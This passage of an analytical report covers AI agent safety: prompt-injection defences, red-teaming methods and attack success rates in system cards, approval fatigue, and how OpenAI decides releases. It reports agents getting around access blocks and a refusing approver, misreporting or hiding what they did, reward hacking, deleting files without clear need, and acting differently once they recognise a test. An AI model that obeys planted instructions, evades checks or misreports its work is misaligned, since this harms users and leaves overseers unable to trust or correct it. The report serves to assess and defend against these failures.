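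Even a perfect link check would only stop an agent from leaking the code through a link. The agent could still email the code or type it into a form, and it could still be misled by false statements on a page it is allowed to open.

In February 2026 OpenAI added further controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an "Elevated Risk" label, which warns users before actions such as connecting to an internal network, and a Lockdown Mode that restricts what ChatGPT can do. The label relies on the user's judgement. Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful but leaves fewer ways for an attack to succeed.

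### Finding attacks and patching them

OpenAI said little about prompt injection when it launched Atlas in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post mostly referred readers to the ChatGPT agent card from July. In December, OpenAI published a much fuller account of how it searches for new attacks on the browser.

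It trained a language model to act as the attacker. The attacking model writes a possible injection, such as an email for the user's inbox, and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent against the injection and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, including where it hesitated or refused. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and can repeat the process several times before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the strategies that succeeded.

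Reinforcement learning suits the problem because an attack may take dozens of steps, and the attacking model gets feedback only at the end, on whether the agent sent the money or the letter. OpenAI also has an advantage over outsiders because only it can see the agent's full reasoning. The company says its system found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside researchers' reports.

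OpenAI then uses the successful attacks to train a new version of the agent. It released one such version to all Atlas users before the December post. The records can also expose weaknesses elsewhere, such as in a monitor or the safety instructions the model receives with each task. OpenAI can also reproduce any new method criminals try and put it through the same process.

An attack works until someone finds it and the fix is ready. OpenAI did not publish attack success rates for Atlas before and after the December update, so outsiders could not tell how much the update had helped. A model trained on many attacks may learn what those attacks look like and remain vulnerable to other kinds.

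### Designs that assume the attack will succeed

A shop may limit the refund an employee can give without a manager's approval, in case the employee doesn't recognise a false complaint. OpenAI uses a similar comparison to argue that agents need limits outside the model, because some manipulation will work. Security engineers call such limits deterministic because they apply the same rule every time. Trained caution and AI monitors only make a bad outcome less likely, so they are probabilistic.

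*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which builds a whole agent around a deterministic limit. A model that sees only the user's request first writes a short program for the task. For the dinner, the program might read the calendar, find a free evening, search for restaurants and show the user three of them. A separate model with no tools can read the restaurant comments. It can return a rating or an opening time to the program, but it cannot add a step that searches for a reset code.

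The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks a set of rules, which might forbid sending anything from the mailbox to an address found on a web page. The Frontier Model Forum emphasises that the guarantee comes from enforcing these rules when the program runs, so it doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

A stranger can still give such an agent false information. For example, a comment falsely saying that the best restaurant has closed might lead it to suggest a worse one. The design also depends on someone writing sensible rules, and it suits tasks whose steps the agent can plan in advance. It does not suit a request like "Do whatever my landlord's email asks" well, because the steps are in the untrusted email.

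Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of realistic agent tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That reduction seems acceptable for a company's payment system, but users of a general assistant might notice the failed tasks more than the added protection.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is a simpler rule about permissions. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following abilities:

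- processing untrusted content;
- reaching private data or sensitive systems;
- changing something or communicating with the outside.

Meta recommends human supervision or another reliable check for any agent that processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can make changes or communicate externally. This list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers actions such as payments.

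The dinner planner has all three abilities. It could give up one by asking the user for a date instead of reading her mailbox, which would take her a few seconds. Giving up an ability would limit other agents more. The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting an email agent process only messages from trusted senders, or send mail only to approved recipients. A sales assistant that could process only messages from trusted senders could not answer a new customer.

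These rules do less to prevent errors and overreach, which can happen without untrusted content. An agent with a shopping account and a saved card can buy the wrong printer ink while complying with the Rule of Two. A spending limit would help more here.

In June 2026 the Forum still listed a more flexible approach, "adaptive least privilege", among its open research questions. An agent would receive each permission only when a task required it and lose it immediately afterwards. The Forum noted that this would be difficult for recurring work, because an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would need the same access again each day.

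### Why people stop reading the requests

Several of these defences end with a request for the user's approval. Each extra request gives her a chance to stop something harmful, but it also takes her attention, and she will find that nearly all the requests are harmless.

Suppose an agent asks for approval ten times a day and an attack is behind one request in 1,000. The user will approve about 1,000 ordinary requests over roughly 100 days before she sees a dangerous one. By then she has learned that clicking "yes" is almost always right. Better training and monitoring would make dangerous requests rarer, so she would be even less likely to look for them.

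When OpenAI designed the link check, it recognised that frequent warnings and false alarms "can train people to click through prompts without thinking". The Frontier Model Forum also warns that approvals which users passively click through may create an "illusion of oversight". It considers checking every output impractical when several agents work in parallel.

There is some evidence that users want fewer permission requests. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to Health, the part of ChatGPT that can read medical records and fitness data. The new default let ChatGPT use connected data without asking each time, unless the user was attempting a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to a friend. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting.

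The figure shows a reasonable preference, since someone who connects her medical records presumably wants ChatGPT to read them. It does not show that the same people would approve a suspicious payment without looking. OpenAI's confirmation results measured only whether the agent asked for approval. To measure approval fatigue directly, a developer would have to plant harmful requests among harmless ones and count how many users refused the harmful ones.

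Recall alone also does not show how well a confirmation system works. An agent that requested approval for every click would have 100% recall but would quickly exhaust its user. A developer would need to report how many unnecessary requests the agent made as well, which OpenAI did not do for ChatGPT agent.

One response is to let software answer the easy approval requests. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an optional "Auto approve" setting for ChatGPT's cloud browser, the successor to ChatGPT agent's browser. With this setting, ChatGPT reviews each new web address and asks the user only if the address seems unsafe. The user sees fewer requests and may read them more carefully, but another probabilistic check replaces her judgement on the rest.

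### What happened to the launch restrictions

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 card that it might revisit Watch Mode, the terminal limits and the decision to disable memory, but it did not say what evidence would be enough. It said that revisiting Watch Mode would depend on progress with other mitigations and on what it learned after release.

Watch Mode appears to have lasted as long as ChatGPT agent did. OpenAI still listed Watch Mode as a safeguard in June 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, and by September it was directing ChatGPT agent users to the new product.

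At first, the new product's cloud browser had tighter limits than its predecessor. According to the July version of OpenAI's help page, it worked only on public pages and could not sign in to websites or complete payments. It could keep running in the background after the user left, but these limits reduced the damage it could do unsupervised.

OpenAI relaxed this supervision requirement within seven weeks. On 25 August it announced that ChatGPT Work could complete tasks on some signed-in websites, so that users could "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". Watch Mode was meant to prevent users from stepping away on email and banking sites. By November the help page described payments with confirmation and contained no general requirement to supervise the agent on sensitive sites.

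The announcement presented unattended work as a benefit and gave no safety reason for allowing it. OpenAI may have had one, because its models had improved since 2025 and it had added the link check and more monitoring. But it did not report a test comparing attacks on signed-in accounts with and without supervision, so users could not judge whether the newer defences made up for the lack of supervision.

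The cloud browser has its own protections. By default, ChatGPT asks before visiting a new website. Users enter passwords in a secure form that the model cannot see, after a separate model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The browser also cannot access the passwords or open accounts on the user's own computer.

These measures make it harder to steal a password or lead the agent to a fraudulent site. They are less useful against instructions planted on a site the user has approved, such as her webmail, where anyone can send her a message. OpenAI also keeps the browser signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. An attack during a restaurant search next week could therefore reach an account she signed in to for a different task.

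The same August update let paying users set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, for example to summarise it. Actions that require approval still wait for the user, but a stranger can now make the agent read an email by sending one.

The terminal limits are harder to trace. OpenAI's June 2026 help page for ChatGPT agent mentioned a terminal for "supported commands" without describing its network access, and the cloud browser's page covers only the browser. Neither document shows whether OpenAI kept, loosened or replaced the 2025 rule.

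OpenAI has brought memory back in a more powerful kind of agent. On 29 September 2026 it introduced "dots", which run continuously on their own cloud computers and can use connected apps. The user decides what a dot may do without asking. On 28 October OpenAI announced that some users could also text their dots, with the same memory as in the app. In both announcements, OpenAI neither mentioned its earlier decision to keep memory out of ChatGPT agent nor explained why the risk had become acceptable. Memory lets a dot continue a project for weeks without repeated explanations, but a false instruction saved on the first day could still affect its work at the end.

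## What developers measure and publish about these hazards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The system card reports that the model followed planted instructions in 31.5% of attempts when it used a web browser without extra safeguards, and in 0.5% with them. Readers need to know how Anthropic ran the test to judge what the 0.5% rate means for a user's risk of financial loss.

### How an injection test works

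Testers start with an environment, a copy of the setting where the agent will work, such as a mock mailbox or a group of web pages. They give the agent an ordinary task and choose a planted goal, the thing an attacker would want it to do instead. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's planted goals, including uploading a file of login details and adding an outside script. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the testers check whether the agent carries them out.

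In Anthropic's browser test, software inserts hostile instructions into pages that the model later views, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. The company counts only the injections that the model viewed, because a model that never reached the hostile page would otherwise look secure.

Test results depend heavily on the attacker. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker sees how the model responds and tries something else. TechRepublic reports that the Fake Chain-of-Thought technique worked in more than 95% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but in fewer than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A static test built on that technique would show a large improvement, even though a real attacker would stop using it and try others.

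Both people and software can act as the adaptive attacker. Anthropic uses Shade, a tool built by the security company Gray Swan, which improves the tool's attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. OpenAI trains its own attacker, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. GPT-Red receives a reward when an attack works, and the defenders receive one when they resist the attack and still finish their original task. If they didn't have to finish the task, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing to read any email.

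### One attempt or ten

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 0.5% per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. At 31.5%, they give 1 − 0.685¹⁰, or about 98%.

Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments, so its results can be compared with the formula. These are the figures for Opus 4.8 with "thinking" on, meaning the model reasons at length before it acts.

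| | Successful attempts | Formula's prediction for ten attempts | Environments with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 31.5% | about 98% | 62.8% |
| With safeguards | 0.5% | about 4.9% | 3.9% |

The formula is close in the second row and far off in the first. Attempts are not independent, because some environments are much easier to attack than others. Without safeguards, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments, and all ten failed in the other 48. Roughly half of the attempts in those 81 environments succeeded. An attacker would usually succeed by the second or third try in one of them, but might never succeed in one of the other 48.

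Differences of this kind make the true figure lower than the formula predicts, while an attacker who learns from each failure makes it higher. The combined effect can't be calculated from the per-attempt rate alone, so a developer has to run the repeated attempts and report in how many scenarios at least one attack succeeded.

A safeguard can also look more effective on one of the two measures than on the other. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, safeguards cut Shade's success rate against Opus 4.8 on a single attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%, a reduction of about 70%. When Shade had 200 attempts to refine its attack, the safeguards cut the share of scenarios in which it succeeded from 57.5% to 37.5%, a reduction of about a third.

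In a third test, the agent operated a computer through its screen. Safeguards again lowered the success rate for single attempts, from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the share of cases in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Anthropic found no statistically significant change, because the test had only 14 cases and the whole increase came from one case in which one of the 200 attempts succeeded.

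The per-attempt rate is more useful when many people's agents each read a hostile page once, because it gives the expected share of victims even if the attempts are not independent. For a company that a thief can email every day, the results for repeated attempts are more useful.

### Comparing the system cards of spring 2026

Opus 4.8 was unusual in having published results for four surfaces, or ways of working: tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. Anthropic tested tool use with the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan built it from attacks that expert red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) had invented against earlier models, keeping those that worked on several of them. An attacker given 100 attempts had a 9.6% chance of success against Opus 4.8 with thinking on, compared with 6.0% against Opus 4.7.

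Opus 4.8 was also easier to attack than Opus 4.7 in computer use, and in coding when both models had safeguards. It was clearly more resistant only in the browser, where Opus 4.7 with safeguards followed 4.2% of injections. But the red-teamers developed those browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on the other models, so the results probably make Opus 4.8 look more resistant than it is.

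The effect of thinking also varied by test. Turning it on lowered the success rate of single attack attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test.

OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, was much shorter. According to VentureBeat, which compared four developers' documents, it consisted of one robustness score for known attacks on connectors. The score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963, which means the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, an increase of about eighteen times. OpenAI did not describe the change as a step backwards.

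OpenAI's 3.7% isn't comparable to Anthropic's 31.5%, because OpenAI tested one surface with attacks it already knew, while Anthropic used attacks that professionals had recently developed for complex websites. VentureBeat makes this point, but it wrongly says that the browser attacker adapted to Opus 4.8 in real time. It also observes that Anthropic's figure is the most useful one available, even though it looks like a liability. A developer that tests its model more rigorously will publish worse numbers, which gives other developers a reason to choose an easy test or not test at all.

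VentureBeat found no comparable figure for Google or Meta. It reports that Google claimed increased resistance for Gemini 3 without giving a number, and that the red-teaming in Google's framework report did not include prompt injection. An earlier VentureBeat article described relative improvements in the Gemini 3 model card but no absolute rates. Meta tested LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails for its openly available Llama models, on the AgentDojo tasks, where it reduced the rate of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%. This result is for the guardrails on a public benchmark and is weak evidence about any particular Meta product.

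### The newest results

OpenAI has since published much more. On 3 August 2026 it updated the GPT-5.6 card with results for indirect injections, which are hidden in emails, files and web pages. TechRepublic reports average attack success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three GPT-5.6 models.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that resistance on its indirect test had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also dropped its old connectors test because recent models had "saturated" it, meaning their scores were too close to perfect to show differences between them.

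The same card includes a worse result from an outside tester, Gray Swan, which tried 1,810 selected attacks against a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, a failure rate of 0.21% would produce only about 3.1% over 15 attempts. Gray Swan's attacks were evidently harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's own, which is unsurprising because OpenAI had used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it.

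Anthropic reported that the largest agent safety gains in its next Opus model, Opus 5, were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's software, and that the attack success rate after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

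The available figures for Google's Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks of agent behaviour, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, had the lowest injection rates, and Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Gray Swan tests | Reported by |
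|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little, because Gray Swan adds new attacks over time and the models may have had different safeguards. The gap between 2% and 94% is too large for these factors to explain. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and such models were generally easier to manipulate, according to the tracker. A business that hosts one itself also has to supply its own defences.

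The best models have improved. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (Help Net Security, December 2025) cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts.

### Why a score of zero may not last

In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. The attacker Shade could not find a successful attack on Anthropic's latest coding agents either, so Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a stronger version of it, using Opus 4.6 and other past models as targets. Given 200 attempts, the new attacker succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 60% of the coding scenarios without extra safeguards on the model or the product. It succeeded because it could find faults that the old attacker was too weak to find, not because the models had become worse at coding safely.

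The browser test has a similar history. Opus 4.8 scored almost zero on Anthropic's previous version, and the company then hired professional red-teamers to build the version that produced the 31.5% result. Opus 5's perfect result on those 129 scenarios is therefore weaker evidence of how it would do on the next set. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would pass all 129 about one time in 20.

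*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks also got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic cites the paper in explaining why a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

Large competitions can find attacks that a developer's own team has missed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed one that Gray Swan organised. Their co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that every model failed at least once. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. Most tests don't require this concealment, although defences such as confirmation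 and supervision depend on the user noticing that something is wrong.

Results from an earlier Gray Swan competition look very different depending on the measure used. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that attackers broke every agent but succeeded in only about one chat in 25. Zou also found that between 15% and 50% of attacks transferred to other models, so a developer's product can be vulnerable to an attack designed for a different model.

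Government testers have found weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT agent and found two ordinary software flaws. At first its experts thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they then combined the flaws with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's computer for that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. Training the model to ignore injected instructions would have addressed only one part of this attack.

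CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, also helped design the analysis for the Gray Swan competition. NIST calls such security evaluations a "continuously moving target".

Gray Swan is not fully independent of the developers whose models it tests. Developers use its tests in their own system cards, their employees helped write the competition paper, and Gray Swan is releasing 12 new benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's model had the worst injection score on the tracker, so the partnership at least did not prevent a poor result. But much of the published evidence about injection now comes from Gray Swan's attacks, and a developer could make its models resistant to those attacks but not to others.

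### Tests of error and overreach

The card for GPT-6 Astra contains some of the most detailed figures on what agents do wrong when no attacker is involved. OpenAI placed the model in realistic workplace software and gave it tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or complicated permissions. All the tasks could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent in writing when to stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default.

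| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

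The purchase of Geoffrey Fowler's eggs would belong in the second row, unauthorised transactions. The policy cut these by about four fifths for Sol. It helped Astra less because Astra already made fewer of them. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because an agent that fails to detect that information is private will not request permission to share it.

OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the 4.3% is not an estimate of how often purchases go wrong in ordinary use. The table also counts outcomes without separating their causes. An agent that misread a request and one that ignored the limits of its authority would both appear under unauthorised transactions. An agent that had permission to buy printer ink but bought the wrong cartridge might not be counted at all.

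OpenAI tested overreach more directly by putting an obstacle in the agent's way, such as an "access denied" message, that the agent was supposed to respect. With both models reasoning at full effort, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and the product's other controls were off. In another test, a second model refused to approve an action the agent proposed. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by repeating much the same command, and Astra never did.

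OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra in place of the earlier model. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave an automated process more permissions than the process needed. Replayed work is probably a better guide to everyday overreach than tests designed to trap the model, but it covers only coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

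The UK AI Security Institute, however, found in a study of 28 September that Astra strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên based on AFP. The two findings can both be true, since a model may behave better in office software than in another setting, but they show the risk of relying on the developer's choice of setting. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in a test does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

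Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the newer model's card, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This awareness is a greater problem for tests of overreach than for tests of injection, because a model that suspects it is being watched can easily leave a forbidden file alone, but it still has to recognise a well-disguised injection before it can resist it.

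Anthropic's account of overreach in Opus 4.8 relied more on observation. The company monitored most of the model's internal traffic, including ordinary work and test runs. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model tried to get around a block on certain websites during an evaluation. Early users also reported that it deleted files when this was "only debatably necessary". Others complained that it hesitated too much and asked unnecessary questions, a usual side effect of making an agent more careful. The 0.01% can't be compared with Astra's 19% because it is a share of all monitored responses, whereas all of Astra's runs began at an obstacle.

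Developers still measure error and overreach less thoroughly than injection, which has public competitions, a shared set of attacks and results for repeated attempts. The closest measure of either hazard on Gray Swan's tracker is "reward hacking", cheating to get a good score without doing the task properly. iAfrica gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that cheats on a task may be more inclined to exceed its authority, but the test does not count unwanted purchases or messages. Plain mistakes are measured least, although they may be the most common problem for many users.

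### What a buyer or regulator can learn

The figures are most reliable for comparisons within one test. A buyer can reasonably conclude from the Opus 4.8 card that safeguards help a great deal in the browser and much less against a persistent attacker in computer use. Safeguards also help some models more than others. Without them, browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, in 14.0% of environments, far fewer than against Opus 4.8. With them, attacks succeeded in 6.2% of environments, slightly more than the 3.9% for Opus 4.8.

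A buyer also has to check which version the figure describes. VentureBeat warns that Anthropic's 0.5% applies to its own browser products, and that businesses that use the model through Anthropic's API do not get the same safeguards. For those businesses, 31.5% may be more relevant.

A regulator would find it difficult to follow progress over several years because few results are comparable. OpenAI has retired its connectors test, and Anthropic says that its latest coding results should not be compared with those in earlier cards because the attacker is new. Both decisions are sensible, since an easy test stops being informative. The figures alone also do not give the chance of a real breach.

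No developer appears to have published a failure rate for injection, error or overreach above which it would not release an agent. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 1.4% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and improved safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk. Anthropic did not say whether 3% would have been too high. When Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in the safeguarded coding test, Anthropic disclosed the decline and released the model, saying that the new balance between robustness and false alarms was better. That may well be right, but outsiders could have checked it if Anthropic had fixed a limit in advance.

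VentureBeat advises buyers to run their own injection tests and set their own pass mark, which a large bank can do but someone who wants help with a grocery order cannot.

Developers sometimes hold a model back because of these hazards. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Thanh Niên, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the required standard for staying within its scope and permissions, or for telling users what work it had done. OpenAI wrote in November that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

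GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. In passages Zvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The newer model's fault may have been much milder, but OpenAI published no limit, so outsiders can't tell how bad GPT-6.1's reports were or how much OpenAI required them to improve.

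## Who decides that an agent is safe enough to release

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to the press why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI does not appear to have said who made the decision or what evidence that person had to see first. If the concern had been the model's knowledge of biology, the public Preparedness Framework would have set out the procedure for deciding.

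### The framework's route to a release

Suppose OpenAI builds an agent that orders goods online and also plans laboratory work far better than earlier models. Its laboratory skill could plausibly bring it to the High threshold in biology and chemistry, so the launch needs a review under the framework. The Safety Advisory Group receives the test results in a Capabilities Report and can also weigh other evidence, such as doubts about whether a test was sound.

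If the Safety Advisory Group decides that the agent has crossed the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. OpenAI expects this report to cover how the launch could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each possibility, how well they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. One entry might describe a user who disguises a request for a dangerous recipe, and list refusal training and account monitoring as safeguards, with test results for both. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.

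The group cannot block a launch. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

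One executive therefore usually makes the decision even here, but the process leaves more of a record. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports and the group's reasoning. Employees can request a summary, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. For major deployments, OpenAI also commits to publishing what it tested, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for the release, although it may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property.

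The framework also limits how OpenAI can weaken a safeguard. Withdrawing one can require a new assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. If there is reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working, OpenAI has to review whether the protection is still sufficient. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own standard, but only if it judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase, acknowledges the change publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

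### What is public about the product route

The agent in this example might also leak addresses or buy things nobody asked for. Those faults fall outside the tracked categories, and much less is public about who has to consider them. The table compares the two routes. OpenAI's internal rules for products may be stricter than its public documents suggest.

| | Preparedness Framework | Product mitigations |
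|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A launch or change that could plausibly bring a system to a capability threshold | A model's move into internal use or public release; no clear public rule for a new feature or permission |
| Written evidence | A Capabilities Report and, above a threshold, a Safeguards Report | Test results and mitigations in the system card; no public list of what reviewers must see |
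| Reviewer | The Safety Advisory Group | Not public, though the Safety Advisory Group "may" take part |
| Who can refuse | The chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse the decision | Not public |
| What OpenAI has promised to publish | Tests, results and reasons for major deployments | Selected reports of misaligned behaviour, since September 2026; no promise of failure rates |
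| Withdrawing a safeguard | A new review if the old reports no longer apply; public notice if the reason is a competitor | No public rule |

The two routes can look similar during testing. Outside red-teamers tested ChatGPT agent for both biological risk and prompt injection, but only the biological tests fed into a procedure that ended with a required standard.

OpenAI still separated the subjects in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, with prompt injection in a chapter on robustness, the tests of overreach in a chapter on alignment, and the tracked categories in a later chapter on preparedness.

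### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Overreach can apparently stop a launch. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would presumably have come out in October, because of faults its researchers found in internal tests.

The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also did worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". According to the Journal's report, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it would go ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. If a user asked such an agent to tidy a shared folder, it might also upload the files to a conversion website, and the user might never find out if its closing report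 left out the upload.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect by becoming less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. The improvement and the fault are related, because a persistent agent has more chances to bypass an obstacle it should have respected. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color quotes Jain on the difficulty of keeping a model within its scope without making it lack initiative. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

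None of the published reasons refers to a capability threshold. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and released it with safeguards, so meeting that threshold did not by itself prevent a launch. Jain said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users about its work. Zvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Altman's explanation makes it sound like a decision about product quality.

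The framework may still have played a part internally. OpenAI plans to address the risk of long-range autonomy by requiring a Safeguards Report on misalignment once a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category. Such a report can rest on the claim that the model consistently follows instructions, even vague ones. OpenAI also wrote that preparing GPT-6 Astra for release had "required stronger protections against cyber abuse and unauthorized actions". An updated model that took more unauthorised actions could have weakened the case that those protections were adequate, and the Safety Advisory Group could have objected.

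On the available evidence, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at its own discretion, as there is no public evidence that its framework required the decision. However, OpenAI's promise in the framework to publish results applies to deployments, so a model it never releases need not leave a public record. Its *Deployment safety* site reports on deployed models, and recent updates include a document for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra.

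Stopping the model still had a serious downside for OpenAI. Zvi praised the company for being "loud about it", but thought the decision left its rival Anthropic in a strong position with Claude Opus 5.5. The decision shows that people inside OpenAI can stop a flagship model because of ordinary agent hazards, which most critics of voluntary safeguards would not have predicted.

Circumstances made the decision to cancel easier than it might be another time. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks, so OpenAI gave up an update but still had a new flagship to sell. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in and a pause in training the week before. It had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so releasing a successor that was worse at this would have been awkward. This one cancellation is therefore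 not strong evidence of what the company would do if it had no recent model to fall back on.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

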